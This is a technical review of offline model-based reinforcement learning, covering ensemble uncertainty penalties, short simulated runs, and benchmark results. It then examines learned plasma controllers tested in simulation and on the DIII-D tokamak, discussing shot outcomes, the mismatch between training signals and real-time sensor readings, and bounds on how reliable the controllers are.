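Rank correlation is 1 if an estimate puts the predictions in exactly the order of their errors and about 0 if it is useless. The best estimate was the standard deviation of the ensemble's combined prediction, which includes both the members' disagreement and the spread each one predicts. On logs from other policies, its correlation was 0.82 for the half-cheetah and 0.79 for the hopper. On the exploiting policies, where a penalty matters most, it stayed at 0.79 for the hopper but fell to 0.61 for the half-cheetah. MOPO's estimate was slightly worse in all four cases.

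Rank correlation measures only whether the estimated errors are in the right order, so an ensemble that understated every error tenfold could still have a rank correlation of 1. A larger $\lambda$ would correct the penalty, but someone would have to find the right value, and ranges computed from the same ensemble would still be far too narrow.

Lu and colleagues also tested whether the uncertainty estimates could flag the worst 1% of prediction errors. The best estimates gave a bad prediction a higher uncertainty than an ordinary one about 93% of the time. But because bad predictions are rare, only about one alarm in four was correct, averaged over stricter and looser alarm settings.

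The errors came in spikes rather than building up steadily over a simulated run, and a run could return to realistic states after a spike. The ensemble's uncertainty also tracked its errors better than it tracked distance from the logged data, and its predictions were sometimes both confident and accurate far from that data. A penalty based on an ensemble's uncertainty therefore allows some behaviour that a rule of staying close to the logged actions would forbid.

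Lu and colleagues found no ideal number of ensemble members for estimating uncertainty. Adding members improved the estimates for some robots and logs and worsened them for others.

In more recent work, Ni and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.80 between an ensemble's disagreement and its accumulated error on one half-cheetah log, although the ensemble had been trained on that same log. *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) uses this signal in training the simulators themselves. The network predicts step after step from its own output until its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold, and only the steps before that point count towards the loss. The threshold comes from the model's own uncertainty estimates after a warm-up period, so an error that these estimates miss does not end the run.

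Tests on MuJoCo cannot reproduce the overconfidence that Char and colleagues' DIII-D simulators showed on the newest shots, because the simulated robots do not change after the training data is collected.

### What goes wrong when simulated runs are short

MOPO and its successors usually simulate only a few steps at a time from logged states, to keep errors from accumulating. Lu and colleagues found that longer runs combined with larger penalties usually did better. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024) found part of the reason in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* by replacing the learned simulator with the physics simulator and changing nothing else.

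With a perfect simulator, the average score of a leading penalty method on nine D4RL logs fell from 97 to 39, even though the policies should have improved. On the three walker logs, it fell from 98 to 8.

The fault lies in how these methods learn the long-term value of an action. They repeatedly update the estimate $Q$ using the reward and the estimated value of the next state:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s')).$$

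If every simulated run lasts five steps, some states can be reached only at the fifth. The estimated values of these states are used to update those of earlier states, but are never corrected themselves because no run continues from them. If one of these estimates is too high, the error spreads to earlier states and the policy steers towards the overvalued state.

Sims and colleagues confirmed this in a small two-dimensional world with known dynamics. Training with 10-step runs instead of 30-step runs made the estimated values grow without limit. Supplying the correct values only at the 0.4% of states reachable in the last step solved the problem. On D4RL, simulator errors could have explained the inflated values only if the simulated rewards had been around $10^8$, but they stayed below 10.

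When the simulator is perfect, all ensemble members agree, so the penalty is zero and nothing holds back the inflated values. Learned simulators tend to disagree far from the logged data, where most of the states reachable only at the last step also lie. Sims and colleagues conclude that penalties had helped mainly because they happened to lower the inflated values at these states. They instead trained several value networks and used the lowest estimate, with no penalty on simulator uncertainty. The resulting policies averaged scores of 96 with the true dynamics and 94 with learned simulators.

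Sonker and colleagues trained their tokamak policy on whole shots, so few states were reachable only at the end of a run. Much of the benefit of penalties on D4RL may therefore not carry over to their procedure. Penalties may still help on a tokamak, though. Sims and colleagues point out that the simulators fitted to the D4RL logs are highly accurate, and that simulator errors may matter more elsewhere. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) describes a version of PPO with a penalty, built for real robots.

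### Long runs, memory and no penalty

Ni and colleagues ran the benchmark experiments closest to the tokamak procedure. They fitted an ensemble of 100 members, drew one member for each simulated run and kept it throughout, trained a policy with a memory of the whole episode, and used no penalty. They tested the method on 33 logs, including the 12 D4RL logs of walking and running robots, nine similar logs from the NeoRL collection, and logs of a robot hand and of a four-legged robot in a maze.

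Long runs reduce the problem that Sims and colleagues found. Over a simulated run of $H$ steps, the target for the value of the first action is

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j r_{j+1} + \gamma^H Q(s_H, \pi(s_H)).$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the uncertain estimate of future rewards at the end of a simulated run has a weight of 0.95 after five steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.006 after 512. A longer run relies less on this estimate and more on simulated rewards, which helps if the simulator is accurate enough.

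To keep long runs from diverging, Ni and colleagues added layer normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network to a fixed size. This limits how far the predicted state can move in one step, so its total movement over a run grows at most linearly with the number of steps. Without layer normalization, predictions for the half-cheetah diverged after about ten steps. Like Char and colleagues' clamping, layer normalization bounds the predictions but does not make them correct.

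The method averaged 80.1 on the D4RL robots, close to the 83.6 of the best penalty-based and similarly cautious methods. It was further behind on NeoRL (64.7 against 73.3) and furthest behind in the maze (28.8 against 64.9). It set the highest average score to date on seven of the 33 logs, though only three of these gains were statistically significant.

Ni and colleagues then changed one part of the method at a time. The hand and maze columns below include only the tasks on which the method scored above zero.

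| Version | D4RL robots | NeoRL robots | Robot hand | Maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, 100 members | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 20 members | 71.6 | 60.3 | 30.0 | 33.2 |
| 5 members | 65.9 | 59.8 | 32.6 | 28.8 |
| Small penalty (0.2) | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
| Large penalty (5) | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |
| Runs stop at the 99th percentile | 45.1 | 36.3 | 16.0 | 38.4 |
| Policy without memory | 75.8 | 66.8 | 36.4 | 1.3 |

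Ensemble size mattered in every group of tasks. On the D4RL robots, ensembles of 100 members scored 14 points higher than ensembles of five. Five had been enough for Chua and colleagues, whose method, PETS, looks a short way ahead and then measures the real state again. A policy that trains on hundreds of simulated steps has much more opportunity to exploit a faulty member. Fitting 100 members took about six hours on one graphics processor, which is little compared with a day of tokamak operation. Sonker and colleagues used 25 members.

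A small penalty barely changed the average D4RL score, but penalties had large effects in both directions on individual logs. A penalty raised the score from 54 to 106 on one hopper log, from 24.5 to 48.2 on another, and from 21 to 36 on one robot-hand log. Each gain required a different penalty size. Strong penalties lowered scores most on logs from poor policies, as in the bandit example.

The rule for ending a simulated run had the largest effect on the robot tasks. In the full method, a run ends when the ensemble members disagree more than they do on any logged step. In the version in the table, it ends when disagreement exceeds the 99th percentile of the logged steps. If each step had an independent 1% chance of exceeding that limit, runs would last 100 steps on average. With the limit at the 90th percentile, they would last ten by the same calculation, and the D4RL average fell to 22.5.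 Under the full method, the longest runs reached between 256 and 1,000 steps on 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes. In the versions with shorter runs, the value estimates inflated as Sims and colleagues had described.

Memory helped less than epistemic POMDP theory suggests. It was decisive in the maze and useful for the hand, but it raised scores by only four points on the D4RL robots and lowered them by two on NeoRL. One likely reason is that where the ensemble members differ little, a robot's full state already determines what it should do next. The robot tasks do not test the case that worries tokamak engineers, in which the real machine responds differently from the log throughout a shot.

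These comparisons also favour the full method because Ni and colleagues tuned its settings first and reused them when they changed one part. They retuned only one setting, for the policy without memory. A five-member ensemble might do better than the table shows if its settings were tuned too.

### Narrow logs and tuning

Ni and colleagues grouped the 33 logs by quality and variety. Their method was among the best on five of the 11 logs from poor policies, five of the seven from moderately good policies with reasonably varied data, and only three of the 15 from fairly good policies that behave in much the same way throughout. They suggest that the ensemble does not yet represent uncertainty well enough in narrow logs. Networks trained on the same few behaviours may agree about others even when the data give no basis for their predictions. The DIII-D log contains many sessions of similar shots,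 so it may be varied for some purposes and narrow for others.

The scores also come from settings chosen in a way that would not be possible in a real deployment. Following common practice, Ni and colleagues selected the learning rate of the policy's memory and the proportion of logged data in the training mix for each log according to how well the final policy performed on the true system. They acknowledge that the method needs a way to choose settings without test runs.

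Lu and colleagues' results show roughly how much tuning on the true system raises scores. With one setting for all 12 logs, their method averaged 49.0. Taking the better of two settings for each log raised the average to 57.8, and an automated search for each log raised it to 65.2. The search could also change the type of penalty and the number of members, so the comparison is not exact, but about a quarter of the final score came from choosing among options that cannot be compared without the true system. The rival methods received similar tuning, so the rankings are fair to them, but all the scores are higher than an engineer with only a log should expect.

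Scores also vary between repeated trainings, which the averages do not show. On one walker log, Ni and colleagues' method averaged 106 over six trainings with a standard deviation of 23. On a hopper log, it averaged 24.5 with a standard deviation of 28.5. This variation matters on a tokamak, where an engineer with one shot has to choose a single policy.

### Forecasts and control on a simulated tokamak

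*From Forecasting to Feedback* (Shi, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is closer to plasma control than the MuJoCo robot experiments. It studies EXL-50U, a compact tokamak of the Chinese company ENN. A physics solver called FGE, which the team had calibrated to one real shot, stands in for the real system. It calculates how the plasma's current and shape respond to the voltages on the magnet coils, in steps of one millisecond. The study tests whether a learned simulator that forecasts well also trains good controllers. It does not use ensembles, but the same question applies to them.

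Shi and colleagues collected four logs from the solver, using the same controller and the same random variation in its commands. In one log, they kept both the physics and the target for the plasma current fixed. In the other three, they varied only the physics, only the target, or both. They varied the physics through four quantities, such as the plasma's conductivity, and the target by moving it from 495 kiloamperes to a value between 200 and 700. For each log, they fitted separate networks to 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 runs, which gave 16 learned simulators.

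The first test measured forecast error on runs of all four kinds, with the commands fixed in advance. When the log varied neither quantity, more data reduced the error on runs of the same kind from 0.345 to 0.135, but raised the average error on the other three kinds from 0.960 to 1.060. The log that varied both quantities was the only one for which overall error fell with every increase in data, from 0.528 to 0.381. However, its error on runs where neither quantity varied was 0.308, more than twice the 0.135 reached with the log that varied neither.

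They then trained policies with PPO in the four simulators that had learned from 5,000 runs, and tested the policies unchanged in the solver. Each policy had to bring the current from 495 kiloamperes to 400, 500 or 600 while holding the plasma's shape, once with standard physics and once with altered physics. A complete test lasted 400 steps, or 0.4 seconds.

| What the log varied | Forecast error | Tests completed | Average share of the test reached | Shortest test |
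|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.829 | 4 of 6 | 88.5% | 37.5% |
| Physics | 0.708 | 5 of 6 | 99.0% | 94.2% |
| Target current | 0.654 | 5 of 6 | 94.7% | 68.2% |
| Both | 0.381 | 5 of 6 | 90.5% | 43.2% |

The simulator with the lowest forecast error did not produce the policy that lasted longest. Three policies each completed 83.3% of tests, but the policy from the most accurate simulator failed 43.2% of the way through its worst test, while the policy from the log that varied only the physics lasted through 94.2% of its worst test. The contrast is sharper on the forecasts most similar to the control task, which had standard physics and a moving target. On these, the simulator from the physics-only log had an error of 1.400, compared with 0.172 for the simulator from the log that varied both.

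The table does not support a ranking of the logs, however. Each of the three policies failed one of its six tests, so the differences in their average shares come from three runs. Even if the six conditions had been drawn at random, which they were not, one failure in six would be compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The results do show that forecast error and completion rate can both hide large differences in how controllers behave.

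All five failures of these policies occurred with standard physics, and all 12 tests with altered physics ran to completion. Altered physics should be the harder condition, so the particular alterations may have made the plasma easier to control. Shi and colleagues ran each condition only once, which is not enough to tell.

They also trained a second policy in each simulator with random noise added to its commands, a common way to try to make a policy robust. These policies completed 5 of 24 tests, while the policies trained without noise completed 19, including the same five. With noise, the average test length fell from 373 steps to 208, and the average error in plasma current in those five tests rose from 10 to 25 kiloamperes.

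The 24 tests come from only four pairs of policies. In all four pairs, the policy trained without noise did better, which would happen by chance one time in 16 if noise made no difference. Shi and colleagues limit their claim to the noise setting they tested. Sonker and colleagues made a different change, adding noise to their policy's inputs, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Still, the result shows that adding noise during training can make a controller much worse on the target system.

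Shi and colleagues list other limits. They trained one policy per simulator and setting. The networks for the two logs with varied physics received the physics parameters as an extra input, but the networks for the other two logs did not, so the effects of the data and the network design cannot be separated. Two logs with the same number of runs also contain different amounts of information if one is more varied. The study does not show why the failed tests ended, whether from loss of the current, an unstable boundary or coils at their limits.

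Before an earlier trial on the real EXL-50U, a learned simulator had closely followed a run of 1,314 steps, and a learned controller had stayed within tolerance inside the simulator. In shot 10311, the operators switched from a PID controller to the learned one 1.6 seconds into the shot, and the plasma drifted away from its target. The team did not include this single shot in the controlled comparison. In this trial, accurate forecasts and good simulated control did not prevent drift on a machine with real sensors and coils.

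### Adding physics models to the ensemble

Networks trained on the same log can all be unreliable in conditions it doesn't cover, however many networks are used. One remedy is to include models that do not depend on the log in the same way. Abbate, Fable and colleagues (2024) tested this on records from the DIII-D tokamak in *Combining physics-based and data-driven predictions for quantitatively accurate models that extrapolate well*. They were motivated by ITER, a much larger tokamak under construction in France. Its operators plan to raise the plasma current in stages, so at each stage they will need predictions for conditions the machine has not yet reached.

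Abbate and colleagues imitated one such stage by fitting neural networks only to the about 13,600 shots with a plasma current below 0.9 million amperes and predicting 196 shots with currents between 1.0 and 1.2 million. For another stage, they fitted networks to shots below 1.2 million amperes and predicted 309 shots above 1.3 million. The alternative to the networks was ASTRA, a code that uses physical equations and a turbulence model to compute how heat and momentum spread through the plasma.

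An ensemble that combined the networks and the physics simulations using a learned rule predicted the higher-current shots better than either kind of model alone. Other ways of adding information, including the use of data from the German tokamak ASDEX Upgrade, gave no significant improvement.

A plausible reason for the gain is that a network fitted to low-current shots has no data on high currents, while the physics code contains laws, such as the conservation of energy, that hold at any current. The code also has errors, for example in its model of turbulence, but they do not come from the logged data.

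Unlike the MuJoCo experiments, this test used measurements from a real machine, with its noise and imperfect sensors. But it tested extrapolation only in plasma current, and the limits of the physics models kept the forecasts to 300 milliseconds, or 15 of the 200 steps in a typical logged shot. The test was open loop, with commands taken from the record, and Abbate and colleagues did not train a policy in the combined ensemble.

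## Two controllers trained this way and run on the DIII-D tokamak

Since 2022, policies trained only in learned simulators have controlled real plasmas on DIII-D. Char and colleagues published the first results in 2023. Sonker and colleagues published a second study in 2026 and a follow-up that November. The three papers describe six shots, one with commands fixed in advance and five with a policy in control. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Princeton wrote most of each paper, so the later two are not independent replications.

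### Pressure and differential rotation, 2023

Char and colleagues trained a policy to track normalized pressure and differential rotation by setting the total power and torque of DIII-D's eight neutral beams. Normalized pressure compares the plasma's pressure with that of the magnetic field and roughly indicates how economical a reactor would be. Differential rotation is the difference in rotation between two surfaces in the plasma, and physicists suspect that a larger difference makes the plasma more stable.

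The simulators learned from 15,534 shots over 18 years of operation, in steps of 100 milliseconds. On the most recent tenth of the shots, which the team held back, the mean prediction for the next step explained 46% of the variation in normalized pressure and 43% of the variation in the main component of rotation. The simulators were also overconfident, with the average calibration gap of 0.26 for pressure mentioned earlier. If the errors follow a bell curve and the only fault is that the stated ranges are too narrow, a gap $A$ means that the real errors are $c$ times as large as stated, where

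$$A = \frac12 - \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan\frac{1}{c}.$$

A gap of 0.26 gives a $c$ of about 2.5, so a range that should contain 90% of the measurements would contain only about 48%. The variation in the policy's training was therefore much smaller than the simulators' errors on recent shots.

The team tested candidate policies in a second set of simulators and chose PPO over soft actor-critic, another common algorithm, because policies trained with PPO did better there. But the second set was trained on the newest shots, so the team had no later shots on which to check those simulators.

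Machine time was scarce. Ian Char, then a doctoral student, had a three-hour slot on June 28, 2022, and returned at the end of August, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring Reinforcement Learning To Control Nuclear Fusion Reactions*.

One shot tested the simulators without a policy. The team searched a grid of constant beam settings for the pair that would bring normalized pressure closest to 1.75 and differential rotation closest to 40 thousand radians per second, and chose 3.6 megawatts of power and 2.1 newton-metres of torque. In shot 191614, these settings brought the pressure very close to its target. Differential rotation rose above its level in the *reference shot*, the past shot that supplied the other settings, but stayed below the target. The simulators had predicted this shortfall, and the team accepted it because more torque would have pushed the pressure too high.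 When the team later simulated the shot 300 times, the real measurements lay within the predicted range.

This is good evidence that the simulators could predict how a familiar shot responds to new beam settings. It is weaker evidence that policies trained in them would work on the tokamak, because a neural network with hundreds of thousands of weights has far more room to exploit a simulator's errors than a search over two constant numbers.

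### Feedback control of pressure ends in a disruption

In shot 191611 the policy controlled the beam power while the team fixed the torque. The policy raised the power to follow a pressure target that rose during the shot. The pressure slightly overshot the last target and began to oscillate. Then the plasma disrupted (its confinement collapsed), and all control was lost.

The team later found a bug. From 4.5 seconds onward, when the beams were being used heavily, their power changed by more than the policy had requested. An example with a single state variable shows how this could cause oscillation. Suppose again that the plant follows $x' = x + b\,u$ with $b = 1$ and the policy applies $u = -0.974\,x$, so that only 3% of a deviation remains after one step. If the hardware doubles every change, each step instead reverses the deviation's sign and leaves 95% of its size, so 59% remains after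 ten steps.

Such a fault affects the policy as if the machine responded more strongly than expected. An engineer could have prepared the policy for it by deliberately widening the range of response strengths in the ensemble. Fitting more ensemble members to the log would not have helped, because the log records the power the beams injected, and the bug lies between the request and the injection.

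Char and colleagues also ran the policy in 100 simulated versions of the shot. In many of them, the plasma could not reach a normalized pressure of 2.5, the highest target used in training, and the policy kept raising the power. In the three highest-scoring versions, the policy reached the target without overshoot or oscillation, using about as much power as in the real shot. They suggest that without the bug, the policy might have tracked the target more reliably.

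That is possible, but the simulations are weak evidence for it, because the best three runs out of 100 will look good for almost any reasonable policy. The simulators also lacked other possible causes of oscillation. For example, they advanced in steps of 100 milliseconds, whereas on the machine the policy sent a new request roughly every 10 milliseconds.

The versions in which the policy kept adding power are more worrying, because raising the pressure of a plasma near its limit can cause a disruption. The training reward had no term for disruptions. The team had also limited the change in each simulated quantity per step to the range seen in most historical data, so a sudden collapse could not happen in simulation. Because this limit applied to every simulator, sampling more of them would not have added disruptions to the training.

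### Feedback control of differential rotation

For shot 191616 the team instead fixed the power at 5 megawatts and let the policy set the torque. The targets for differential rotation decreased in steps, and the policy tracked them poorly. At 4 seconds it correctly cut the torque and the rotation fell to the target, but the policy then observed the rotation falling too quickly and raised the torque again.

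Differential rotation was also hard to control in simulations of this shot, so this time the ensemble reproduced the problem. Char and colleagues suspect that the policy avoided large torque changes because they would have disturbed the pressure, which it could track more reliably.

The test may have made this worse. In training, the policy set both power and torque, so it could lower the torque and use power to keep the pressure steady. On the machine it controlled only one of the two, which the simulated episodes had not prepared it for.

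The team ran out of time to test DIII-D's existing pressure controllers under the same conditions, and wrote that those controllers would probably track pressure more reliably. There was no existing controller for differential rotation to compare with. The team described the work as first steps and the pressure tracking as promising, which fits the results, since the policy had learned from logs alone and raised the power when the target rose.

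### Thirteen algorithms ranked in simulation

Sonker and colleagues set out to control the whole rotation curve, from the plasma's centre to its edge. To choose an algorithm, they compared 13 in simulation on three similar shots. The table gives the tracking error for five of them (lower is better). The last three columns show the error at single points, from near the centre to near the edge.

| Algorithm | Learned from | Whole curve | Near centre | Middle | Near edge |
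|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Simulators | 29.5 | 45.8 | 30.2 | 21.1 |
| EDAC | Log | 32.1 | 47.1 | 34.2 | 19.3 |
| MOBILE | Log and simulators | 33.0 | 45.6 | 38.0 | 20.1 |
| Imitation of operators | Log | 36.5 | 50.2 | 35.3 | 23.5 |
| MOPO | Log and simulators | 84.6 | 76.8 | 56.2 | 31.9 |

EDAC learns the value of actions directly from the log and lowers its estimates where its networks disagree. MOBILE, like MOPO, trains partly in simulators and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Sonker and colleagues conclude that penalties made policies too cautious for this task. MOPO's result is consistent with that conclusion, but MOBILE came third, so the kind of penalty also seems to matter.

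PPO beat EDAC by 8% overall. The gain came from the region between the plasma's centre and its edge. Near the centre, the top three were within their margins of error, and near the edge, EDAC and MOBILE did slightly better than PPO.

The test also favoured PPO, because the test environment was the average of the 25 simulators in which its policy had trained. If all 25 overestimate how much gas slows the plasma, for example, PPO will learn to rely on gas and will score well in the test by doing so. EDAC and the imitation method never trained in the simulators, so they could not learn such errors, which may explain part of PPO's lead over them. Access to the simulators was not enough for a good score, though, since MOPO and the algorithm that came last, with an error of 91.4, also had it.

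The follow-up by Sonker, Hu and colleagues gives a rough idea of the size of this advantage, because they tested their policies in both a recurrent and a transformer simulator. On rotation, the total penalty was higher in the transformer simulator than in the recurrent one, by 22% for the policy with recurrent memory and by 32% for the policy that received the time. The simple policy without memory, which was closest in design to the one they ran on the machine, did 3% better in the transformer simulator.

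This suggests that PPO gained only a small advantage from being ranked in the simulator it was trained in. But the transformer learned from the same log, so both simulators share any errors that come from it. Only the PPO policy ran on the tokamak, so it is unknown how EDAC or plain imitation would have done there.

### Shot 203022

The policy took control 1.5 seconds into the shot, at the start of the flat top. The target rotation dropped at 3 seconds and rose again at 4.5 seconds. At first the policy quickly adjusted the torque to bring the rotation towards the target. When the target dropped, it raised the beam power a little, reduced the torque slightly and sharply increased the gas, and the rotation fell. Reducing the torque and adding gas were sensible responses, since less torque means less push and the added gas particles start out slow.

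It is less clear whether they caused the fall. Sonker and colleagues write that the gas alone could not explain the size of the change, and the torque did not stay lower. They suggest that a transient locked the plasma into a state of slower rotation.

The third target nearly matched the plasma's existing rotation, and the policy stopped making adjustments. The close match is weak evidence of good tracking, because it means that just before 4.5 seconds the plasma had been above the previous, lower target by nearly the whole height of the step. Soon after 4.5 seconds the rotation near the core jumped, then returned towards the target at about 5.2 seconds without any action by the policy. The team looked for tearing modes and large sawtooth crashes, two kinds of instability, and found no clear evidence of either. The plasma's rotation can therefore change considerably for reasons unrelated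 to the commands, which makes it harder to credit the policy with the fall at 3 seconds. A repeat of the shot with the settings frozen would have shown how much the rotation changes by itself.

The rotation stayed offset from its target throughout the shot. The published curves show the real-time estimate, which was the policy's own input, so the policy received this error and did not remove it. A constant bias in the estimate cannot by itself explain the offset. If that were the only problem, a policy that corrected its measured error would have made the published curves match, and the offset would have been only in the plasma's true rotation, which the curves do not show.

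Sonker and colleagues then simulated the experiment in the averaged ensemble. The policy moved its four settings in broadly the same directions as on the machine, though by different amounts. It tracked the targets well, so the averaged simulator did not reproduce the offset. The policy also did well with a target that rose and then fell, which they did not try on the machine. They do not report running the policy in each of the 25 members separately, as Char and colleagues had done with their sampled simulators. A similar offset in one member would have meant that the ensemble covered the problem but the training failed to solve it. If no member had produced one, the problem would lie outside the ensemble.

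The paper describes the transfer to the machine as promising and the policy's adjustments as coordinated. An earlier conference abstract, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation and Density Profile Control in Tokamaks*, reports "successful control of rotation profiles". The shot supports part of this. The policy did not push the plasma the wrong way, as it could have if the operators' reactions in the log had misled every ensemble member about the direction of a response. It also ran in real time on real sensors, without being adjusted on the machine. However, a claim that it tracked the whole curve successfully would need a smaller offset, or at least a shot with a worse controller for comparison.

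### Mismatch between training and real-time signals

Sonker and colleagues give three explanations for the gap between simulation and the tokamak: different sensor signals, faulty actuators and drift. They emphasize the sensor signals most.

The smooth rotation curves used in training come from a program called Zipfit. The noisier real-time estimates come from RTCAKENN, which averages the outputs of ten neural networks. Shousha, Seo and colleagues (2023) trained RTCAKENN on 18,959 moments from 696 shots to imitate CAKE, a slower and more thorough reconstruction (*Machine learning-based real-time kinetic profile reconstruction in DIII-D*). RTCAKENN runs in under 8 milliseconds, and its typical error on unseen data was about 5% for every quantity except rotation, where it was larger.

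A policy that controls rotation depends on RTCAKENN's least accurate output. Even if RTCAKENN reproduced CAKE perfectly, its output would differ from Zipfit's, because CAKE and Zipfit are different reconstructions. The way RTCAKENN handles missing measurements could also mislead a policy. If the instrument that measures rotation is unavailable, RTCAKENN can estimate rotation from other quantities. If the instrument stops partway through a shot, RTCAKENN may keep using the last valid reading. A policy that adjusts its settings a little at every step would then keep adjusting them in the same direction, because the reading would never show any improvement.

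Adding more ensemble members would not represent this mismatch, because each member predicts how the plasma responds to a command, and the mismatch is in the information about the plasma that the policy receives before it chooses the command. In the example above, suppose the policy reads $x + 1$ when the true deviation is $x$, and so applies $u = -0.974\,(x+1)$. The plant then stops changing only when $x = -1$, whether $b$ is $0.8$, $1.0$ or $1.2$, so training on all three teaches the policy nothing about the error in the reading.

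Both teams led by Sonker tried to fix this by fitting the simulators to RTCAKENN's estimates, but the networks learned poorly because the estimates were too noisy.

### Faulty actuators and drift

During the session, Sonker and colleagues also had trouble with the gyrotrons, which supply the microwave heating, and with the beams' response to commands. They describe such faults as common. Adding ensemble members would not cover these faults or the 2023 bug as long as every member assumes that the machine carries out each command in full.

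Engineers can add faults to the simulation, for example by switching off one heater at a random moment in some episodes. They need to choose the faults carefully, because in the simulated tokamak of Shi and colleagues, random noise on the commands during training made policies much less reliable.

Drift is the only one of the three causes that an ensemble could represent, since it changes how the plasma responds. Sonker and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeating the commands from an old shot no longer reproduces it. But adding members to the ensemble would not help much, because resamples of the whole log all blend old and new shots in nearly the same proportion, as calculated earlier.

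Ensemble members fitted to different periods would differ more. For example, an engineer could fit five members to each of five periods, and a policy with memory could learn to infer which period the present machine resembles. But each member would have only a fifth of the data, and even the members for the newest period would not cover an upgrade made after the log ends.

### A follow-up with simulated sensor readings

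In their follow-up, Sonker, Hu and colleagues modelled the sensor mismatch. They collected pairs of Zipfit and RTCAKENN curves from about 5,000 shots and trained a network, the *converter*, to predict the RTCAKENN curve from the Zipfit one. In each simulated step, the dynamics and the reward still use the smooth Zipfit curves, while the policy receives a random draw from the converter's prediction.

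They then measured the effect of the mismatch. The table shows the policy's total reward in simulation when it receives converted readings, where zero is a perfect score.

| Task | Test simulator | Trained on smooth curves | Trained with the converter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Recurrent | −1032 | −405 |
| Rotation | Transformer | −1544 | −482 |
| Electron temperature | Recurrent | −353 | −247 |
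| Electron temperature | Transformer | −604 | −357 |

The rotation policy scored −299 in the recurrent simulator with smooth readings. Converted readings made its total penalty 3.5 times as large, although the simulated plasma was the same. For this policy, an error absent from every ensemble member did far more harm than switching to a different kind of simulator. Training with the converter removed most of the added penalty, but the score was still 36% worse than with smooth readings.

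This test has the same weakness as the ranking of algorithms, because the converter supplied the readings in both training and testing. In the one check with real data, the team gave the policy recorded RTCAKENN readings and compared its actions with those it chose from converted readings for the same moments. The two sets of actions had a correlation of 0.97. For rotation, 83% of the actions chosen from real readings fell within the range produced by repeated draws from the converter. The check covers only single decisions, because the recorded plasma did not respond to the policy's choices.

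The converter also explains only about two thirds of the variation in the real-time signals and treats the rest as random noise, drawn anew at every step. Like the input noise in the first rotation study, this noise does not prepare the policy for errors that last a whole shot. One remedy would be to fit several converters and use one throughout each episode.

Unlike the old policy, the new ones also received a summary of the simulators' internal memory, so that they could adapt to the state of the plasma. The team also added a running sum of past errors to the policy's inputs and reward to prevent lasting offsets. The sum fades by 10% at each step, so a constant error $e$ builds up to $10e$. With the weight the team chose, this adds a penalty of $0.2 \times (10e)^2 = 20e^2$, which makes the total penalty for a lasting error 21 times as large as under the old reward. The penalty for an error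 of the same size that changes sign at every step rises by only about 6%.

### Two more shots

The follow-up reports two shots on DIII-D. A different policy controlled each shot from 1.5 seconds. The errors cover the period up to 4 seconds.

| | Shot 206591, rotation | Shot 206589, electron temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Average target | 139 km/s | 1.40 keV |
| Typical (root mean squared) error | 27 km/s | 0.72 keV |
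| Error relative to target | 20% | 52% |
| Average offset | +10 km/s | +0.56 keV |

In the rotation shot, the average offset was about 7% of the target and accounted for only 14% of the squared error. This suggests some progress on lasting errors, although offsets of opposite sign at different places or times can cancel in the average. The first rotation study gives no comparable figures for its real shot, so the size of any improvement is unknown.

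The same shot also shows a sensor problem. Just after the policy took over, the measured rotation spiked, which the team attributes largely to faulty measurement. The policy cut the beam power to bring the rotation down, overshot, and then used microwave heating to bring it back up, disturbing a real plasma in response to a mostly false reading. The converter had prepared the policy for ordinary noise, but the team lists sensor and actuator failures among the things the training still leaves out.

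Temperature control was much less accurate, and a lasting offset from the target accounted for 60% of the squared error. The temperature was already rising steeply when the policy took over. The policy reduced the beam power and left the microwave heating off, which was right for a plasma that was too hot, but the temperature stayed above the target. It is unclear from the published figures whether the policy was weak or the plasma could not have reached the target in time.

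The simulators' limited accuracy helps explain why such errors are hard to avoid. Sonker, Hu and colleagues measured how well the recurrent simulators predict logged shots when they run on their own output. The simulators explained 99% of the variation in the main component of rotation one step ahead, but only 65% twenty steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. For the second component, they explained 47% at twenty steps. The policy controlled the plasma for at least 2.5 seconds. Feedback can correct many of the resulting errors, but the policy learned how to respond to feedback in simulations that had been running on their own predictions for far longer than 20 steps.

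### What six shots can prove

The evidence these shots give about reliability depends on how failure is defined. If failure means losing the plasma, none of the three shots reported in 2026 failed, and the zero-failure bound from the section on replayed runs is $1 - 0.05^{1/3}$, or 63%. This pools three policies and two tasks. For any one policy, the bound is still the 95% given earlier.

Including the two feedback shots from 2023, there was one loss in five shots. The one-sided 95% confidence bounds on the true loss rate are 1% and 66%. If failure instead means a persistent offset, shot 203022 failed, but one failure in one attempt shows only that the failure rate is probably above 5%.

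The bound also assumes that the published shots include every attempt. The conference abstract refers to "initial shots", while the 2026 rotation paper presents one. If the team chose the best of several, the bound is too low. To bring the bound below 5%, a policy would need 59 shots in a row without a loss. That is a little over 2% of the shots DIII-D runs in an average year, so it is possible in principle, but it is far more than any of these teams received.

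The software around the policy also contributes to the safety of a shot. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that runs machine-learning controllers on the tokamak. It limits every command to a fixed range, and if an essential measurement is missing, the controller sends no command at that step. Rothstein and colleagues note that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad action. These limits protect the machine from a poor policy, so a shot without damage is not by itself evidence that the policy was robust. Sending no command when data is missing also creates a situation that will be absent from the policy's training unless engineers simulate it.

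Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, also trained a policy in a learned model of the plasma. On DIII-D, the policy adjusted the beams and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted likelihood of a tearing instability below a threshold.

Rothstein and colleagues report accurate control of the full curves of rotation and density without a trained policy. A network reduces the plasma's state to about ten numbers that change roughly linearly, and at every step the controller solves a small optimisation problem to choose the next commands. This is a form of model predictive control, like PETS. Each decision takes up to about 14 milliseconds, which fits within the 20-millisecond cycle.

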